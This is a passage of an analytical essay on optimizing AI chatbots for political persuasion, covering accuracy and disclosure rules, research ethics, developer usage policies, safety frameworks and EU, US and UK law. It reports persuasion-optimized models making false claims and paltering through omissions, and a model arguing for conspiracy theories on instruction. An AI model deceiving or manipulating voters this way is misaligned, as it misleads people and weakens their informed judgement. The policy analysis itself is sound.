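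Another argument in favor is that small groups would gain an advocate. A tenants' association may be unable to pay professional canvassers, but it could afford a chatbot. Jones and Bergen list grassroots campaigns among the groups with a reason to use persuasive models, alongside lobbyists and public relations firms. But the landlords can buy a chatbot too, and perhaps a better one, so cheap models help small groups only if expensive ones aren't much more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that access to the most capable AI could decide political contests, even when rivals have stronger cases.

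If both sides have equally good systems, their effects on opinion may cancel out, a possibility Jones and Bergen also raise, but voters would still read both sides' inaccurate claims. Suppose one chatbot moves a voter up 10 points and its rival moves them back down. With six or seven inaccurate claims in each conversation, the voter ends with the same opinion after reading about 13 inaccurate claims. Jones and Bergen's most hopeful suggestion is that true arguments will win when every position has a skilled advocate. The experiments on false claims give limited support for this.

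The last argument is that the ability to persuade also helps to correct false beliefs. This is true, but developers don't need to reward a model for changing opinions to get one that can correct falsehoods. The models in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues argued people out of false beliefs without any training aimed at changing opinions, so the experiments support such training less than they might seem to.

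### Optimizing under conditions

The mildest restriction between a ban and complete freedom is an accuracy requirement. Wei and colleagues define "aligned persuasion" as changing beliefs as much as possible while keeping a separate score for honest and uncoercive behaviour above a minimum. This is stricter than the penalty they used in training, because it rules out any reply that falls short of the minimum, however persuasive it is.

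An accuracy requirement addresses concerns about truth better than concerns about autonomy. Anna would meet it because she told Bob nothing false. To stop her, the requirement would have to cover important omissions, and it is much harder to agree on which omissions are important than on whether a figure is correct.

Disclosure has the opposite strengths. Breakey provides the argument for it, which is that people who know a speaker will leave out contrary evidence can decide whether to listen. The chatbot would have to disclose its goal as well as that it is a machine. Earlier experiments suggest that disclosing the goal matters, because labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, while Orchinik and Rand found that a warning about persuasion weakened the model's effect.

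Disclosure wouldn't make campaign chatbots useless, because participants in the voter study knew the AI would try to persuade them and still changed their preferences. It might lose a campaign some goodwill. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) argues that if people see automated persuasion as damaging to public debate, its consequences could go well beyond its effect on attitudes. But a campaign that could succeed only by hiding what its chatbot was doing would fail what Breakey calls the sunlight test. Voters also can't tell from disclosure which claims are false, so it works best with an accuracy requirement.

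Some people might accept optimization only for conclusions that strong evidence supports, such as the safety of an approved vaccine. The attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs come closest to this in practice. But someone would have to decide which conclusions qualify, and a company or government that did so would be choosing which opinions to spread among its users or voters. Scientific agreement helps only with the factual part of a policy question. Being right is also not a complete defence, because Breakey's objection to Anna applies even if she is right about abortion.

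Hewitt and colleagues try to avoid the question of who decides by judging influence against a procedure, the deliberative poll. A random sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then states its views again. People who disagree about the right answer may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

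The researchers compared the opinion changes in their experiment with those after deliberation in four earlier American polls on the same 65 proposals. Opinions tended to move in the same direction after a conversation with a model as after deliberation, but the control group, who had only talked about travel, showed no such association. This is encouraging evidence about ordinary chatbots, which nobody had optimized to persuade. Less encouragingly, the conversations left people's opinions slightly further apart, whereas deliberation had brought them closer together. However, the difference between the conversation and control groups was not statistically significant.

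Hewitt and colleagues do not suggest training models to match the polls, because a model could produce the same change of opinion by very different means. Rewarding a model for matching the polls would teach it to move people towards what deliberating citizens had concluded, whether or not it gave those people the chance to deliberate. The polls are more useful for monitoring models trained for other purposes.

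*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that developers should instead design AI to support public deliberation, for example by making it easier to take part and by finding agreement that partisan framing hides. It cites Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali, who would keep language models away from formal democratic processes but use them to help citizens find information and hold leaders to account. On this view, optimizing for persuasion is a mistake even when the claims are accurate, because it aims at a particular answer. The paper acknowledges that the parts of such a system have worked only in carefully designed settings, so it is not yet a proven alternative.

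### Building persuasive models in order to study them

Another view is that only researchers should optimize models for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom were at the UK government's AI Security Institute, did this. They say their work can help anticipate how persuasive AI could become and show policymakers which risks deserve attention. The results did change expectations, for example by showing that personalization mattered less than many people had feared.

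The objection is that the same results help people who want to persuade for bad reasons. Dalmiere and colleagues report that fine-tuning on persuasive arguments is an effective and fairly lightweight way to make a model more persuasive. They also warn that people could use persuasive text for manipulation or disinformation, especially on issues where the public has no firm opinions. They call for more research on transparency, detection and regulation. *I understand your perspective* acknowledges that developers could use its findings to target particular groups.

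Publishing the information prompt probably helps campaigns little, because any campaign could have thought of that instruction. Publishing a working reward model, or the tens of thousands of conversations needed to train one, would save a campaign far more effort. Researchers can therefore publish their results and share the trained model and its data only with people who need to check them, although this makes the work harder for outsiders to repeat.

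Researchers can also avoid building a persuasive model when their question doesn't require one. Hackenburg and colleagues learned a great deal from ordinary models with different prompts, and Hewitt and colleagues measured influence without instructing models to persuade. But finding out how optimization affects accuracy requires optimizing a model. Wei and colleagues optimized one using a language model as the listener, so they misled no one, but it is uncertain how well their results apply to people.

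Experiments on people are also risky because participants leave with opinions that a machine has changed and sometimes with false information. The UK participants learned at the end that the AI had been trying to persuade them, but knowing that doesn't tell someone which claims were wrong. The conspiracy experiments set a better standard, because everyone who had heard the case for a theory later received a correction. Researchers who optimize a model for political persuasion could similarly send each participant a list of the inaccurate claims from their conversation. This would add little cost because the researchers already pay for fact-checking, but they would have to check the claims while the participant was still available.

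## Developers' rules and laws on persuasive AI

Few of the rules in force in late 2026 deal directly with optimizing a model to persuade. Most concern who uses the model, what is hidden from voters or what harm the model causes. To illustrate what they cover, suppose a candidate's website has a chatbot that argues for her election. A reward model chooses each reply from 12 drafts, as in the UK levers study. The chatbot tells voters that it is an AI working for her. Nobody has told it to lie, but some of its claims are false.

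### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI does not allow campaign chatbots on its services, however accurate they are. Its *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. A help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines campaigning as generating or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The page also rules out campaign chatbots that talk to the public, and individualized messages even if a person reviews them before sending. The texting chatbots that firms supplied to campaigns in 2026 would break these rules if they ran on OpenAI's models.

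A campaign may still use ChatGPT to suggest slogans, summarize polls or draft a speech that a person will deliver. The limit therefore depends on scale and automation, and little on accuracy. OpenAI says the restrictions are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. A chatbot that argues for a policy such as net zero, without involving a candidate, party or ballot measure, isn't campaigning under OpenAI's definition, although the bans on lobbying and on manipulating or deceiving people might still apply.

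The November policy also bars customers from using OpenAI's models to supply scores, rankings or rewards for training substitutes for those models. This rule would probably not cover the candidate's reward model, which picks among finished replies and is not used to train another model. OpenAI's stated worry is that other models will gain capabilities without the matching safeguards, a concern that has little to do with persuasion.

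A separate document, the Model Spec, describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) prohibits content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, and neither developers nor users can override this rule. The model may write a persuasive speech for a general audience, but not a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities. If a 41-year-old father asks the model to talk him out of voting for a candidate, it should offer neutral information on his concerns and general arguments for the other side. It should not tailor the argument to him, because anyone could then evade the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

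This rule restricts personalization, which added little to persuasiveness in the UK levers study, but not information prompts or reward models, which generally added more. There may be other reasons to ban targeting, such as privacy, but a ban does little to limit how persuasive a model can be.

The Model Spec's default on honesty is broader. Models should not intentionally make untrue statements or deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, which would cover much paltering. However, a developer can explicitly instruct the model to override this default. A developer can also have the model argue one side of an issue without the user knowing, though OpenAI warns that misleading people may violate its usage policies. Even with the default on, the candidate's chatbot could send unintentional errors that the reward model happened to favour.

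OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. The notes mention new guidance on teenagers and on questions with false premises, along with unspecified small edits, but no change on political persuasion.

Models don't always follow these documents. In *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average for following OpenAI's specification but lower on avoiding political manipulation. The main scores came from judge models made by the same company as the model under test, so a shared blind spot could have hidden some failures.

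### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic once had a similar ban on promoting any candidate, party, issue or position. The company replaced this ban after users complained that it also got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The revised policy prohibits content designed to mislead voters, targeting based on individual profiles, and automated messages that conceal their artificial origin. In a 2026 statement on elections, Anthropic repeated the ban on deceptive campaigns and described the automated classifiers and investigators it uses to find violations.

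The candidate's chatbot might be acceptable under these rules, because it discloses what it is and uses no voter profiles. It probably wouldn't be if the reward model also received each voter's age and party. It is less clear how the rules apply to the chatbot's false claims, because the campaign designed it to persuade and only tolerated its errors. The rules also ban systematic requests for votes that could undermine election integrity, but this wording is so vague that it could include or exclude the chatbot.

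A campaign might instead fine-tune an open model on Claude's most persuasive replies. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, lists a version of Anthropic's policy effective 12 November 2026 that prohibits training other models on Claude's output without permission.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its counterpart to the Model Spec, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid deception, including false impressions created through selective emphasis or technically true statements. Under these rules, persuasive writing that a user has asked for doesn't count as lying, because the user knows it is one-sided. In practice, Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories in almost every conversation where Costello and colleagues told it to.

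Anthropic also publishes a test of even-handedness, which compares a model's answers to matching requests from opposing political viewpoints. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4 and about level with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results come from a company testing its own product. The test also measures whether a model helps both sides equally well, not whether its claims are true, so a model could write equally polished arguments for two candidates and still make more false claims for one of them.

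Google's generative AI policy, revised in December 2024, and Meta's terms for Llama 3.1 have no general ban on campaigning. Google prohibits misleading claims about democratic processes when the purpose is to deceive. Meta prohibits disinformation and passing off the model's output as human. Both would probably permit the candidate's chatbot, since it tells users it is an AI and nobody set out to deceive.

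### Persuasion in safety frameworks

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a danger to test for before releasing a model. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. One example of a "high" risk was a model as persuasive as a top campaign operative. The company committed not to deploy a high-risk model unless safeguards had reduced the risk.

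OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. It said the framework now covered only severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion didn't meet its criteria. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec, its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told the magazine that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as an issue for society and regulators, or handle it through its rules on model development and use.

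About a year later, the expert comparison found that AI was more persuasive in text chats than professional canvassers and champion debaters. Under the old framework, this would have been evidence that some models had reached the "high" level. Usage rules are a weaker safeguard than testing before release, because they work only if the company notices a violation.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that call for extra precautions. The new category covers only models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. A model that shifted opinion on a policy question by 10 points would probably not meet that threshold.

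European rules give OpenAI a reason to keep assessing persuasion anyway. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this commitment, and Meta declined to sign.

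The UK AI Security Institute has produced some of the best measurements of persuasion through its part in the UK levers study and later work. But it is a research body, not a regulator, so it can't stop a company from releasing a persuasive model.

### European law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating optimization itself. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if all of these conditions are met:

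- the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- it causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A regulator would struggle to apply Article 5 of the EU's AI Act to the candidate's chatbot. The reward model is designed to change decisions, and the European Commission recognizes in its guidelines on the article that a system can learn manipulative techniques from human feedback without anyone intending it. But the regulator would have to show that the chosen replies impaired voters' judgement instead of giving them good reasons, and philosophers still dispute that distinction. It would also have to show significant harm, and it is unclear whether voting for a different candidate counts.

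The Act also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, a category that fits this chatbot much better. The duties for such systems include risk management and human oversight, but they had not taken effect by late 2026. The systems must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy once the duties apply, meaning how well they do their intended job. A chatbot built to persuade could arguably do that job well while making false claims.

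The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025 and covers messages that a campaign produces itself as well as advertisements it buys. A campaign chatbot's replies would probably need a label identifying them as political advertising and naming the sponsor, with a link to details of the funding and the election concerned. Voters could then see who is trying to persuade them, but not that a reward model was used to choose the words. The regulation doesn't require the content to be true.

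It requires a campaign to get a voter's explicit consent before using their personal data to target online political advertising, and it bans profiling voters with sensitive data such as their political opinions. A reward model that received a voter's party from a database would very likely break the ban on profiling. It is less clear whether the ban covers a reward model that reads only what the voter has just typed, even though that text may reveal the same opinions.

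### American law

The United States has no federal law against optimizing a model for political persuasion. The closest laws deal with disclosure, fake media or physical harm.

| Rule | What it covers | Effect on the candidate's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Federal election rules | Political committees' public websites must state who paid for them | The site needs a notice |
| Federal ruling on robocalls (2024) | AI-generated voices count as artificial voices, which generally need consent when calling mobile phones | None unless the chatbot makes voice calls |
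| California's law on bots (in force since 2019) | Hiding that an online account is a bot in order to deceive someone and influence their vote | None, because it says it is a bot |
| Texas's AI law (in force since January 2026) | Systems built or used to manipulate people into self-harm, violence or crime | None |
| Many states' laws on election deepfakes | Realistic fake images, audio or video of candidates | None, because it writes only text |

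A campaign using the chatbot to support a congressional candidate could therefore comply with all these rules and still choose every reply for its effect on opinion. California's law would matter only if the campaign presented the chatbot as human, and experiments suggest that disclosing that a chatbot is an AI reduces its persuasive effect only slightly.

A US law requiring accuracy would face a constitutional obstacle. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours and rejected the idea that a statement loses free-speech protection simply because it is false. A federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false campaign statements in 2016. Courts are wary of such laws partly because they let officials decide which political claims are true and let opponents tie up a campaign with complaints before a vote.

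Defamation law covers some false claims about an opponent, but not a wrong figure about hospital waiting times. A candidate who sues must show that the speaker knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A campaign that measured its chatbot's error rate and left the errors in might therefore be easier to sue than one that never checked, which would give campaigns a reason not to check.

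Britain allows slightly more regulation. Its election law prohibits false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, unless the speaker had reasonable grounds to believe them. The law would not cover most of the inaccurate claims in the UK levers study, because they concerned policies.

### Models outside a developer's control

A developer can enforce its terms by cutting off a customer, but this doesn't work once a campaign has its own copy of a model. In January 2024, in its first known action of this kind, OpenAI barred the start-up Delphi, which had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a political group supporting him. The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* adds that the group reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model.

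Open models also come with much looser terms. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allows fine-tuning, and Meta can't observe what a copy on someone else's computer writes. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open models, which it described as designed for teams that want to run and customize them on their own systems. Their Apache 2.0 licence doesn't ban campaigning, so the candidate could still build her chatbot on an OpenAI model.

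Developers would keep some control if the best reward models depended on commercial services, as the one in the UK levers study did. OpenAI could refuse to train one for a campaign. That refusal would no longer matter if an open reward model worked as well, or if someone published a good one.

Laws that apply to whoever runs the chatbot avoid this weakness. The EU's labelling duty is the same whether a campaign uses GPT or its own copy of Llama. A rule on manipulation or accuracy would be harder to enforce, because a regulator would need the conversations, the rejected replies and the reward model's scores. None of the political advertising rules described here requires a campaign to keep all three.
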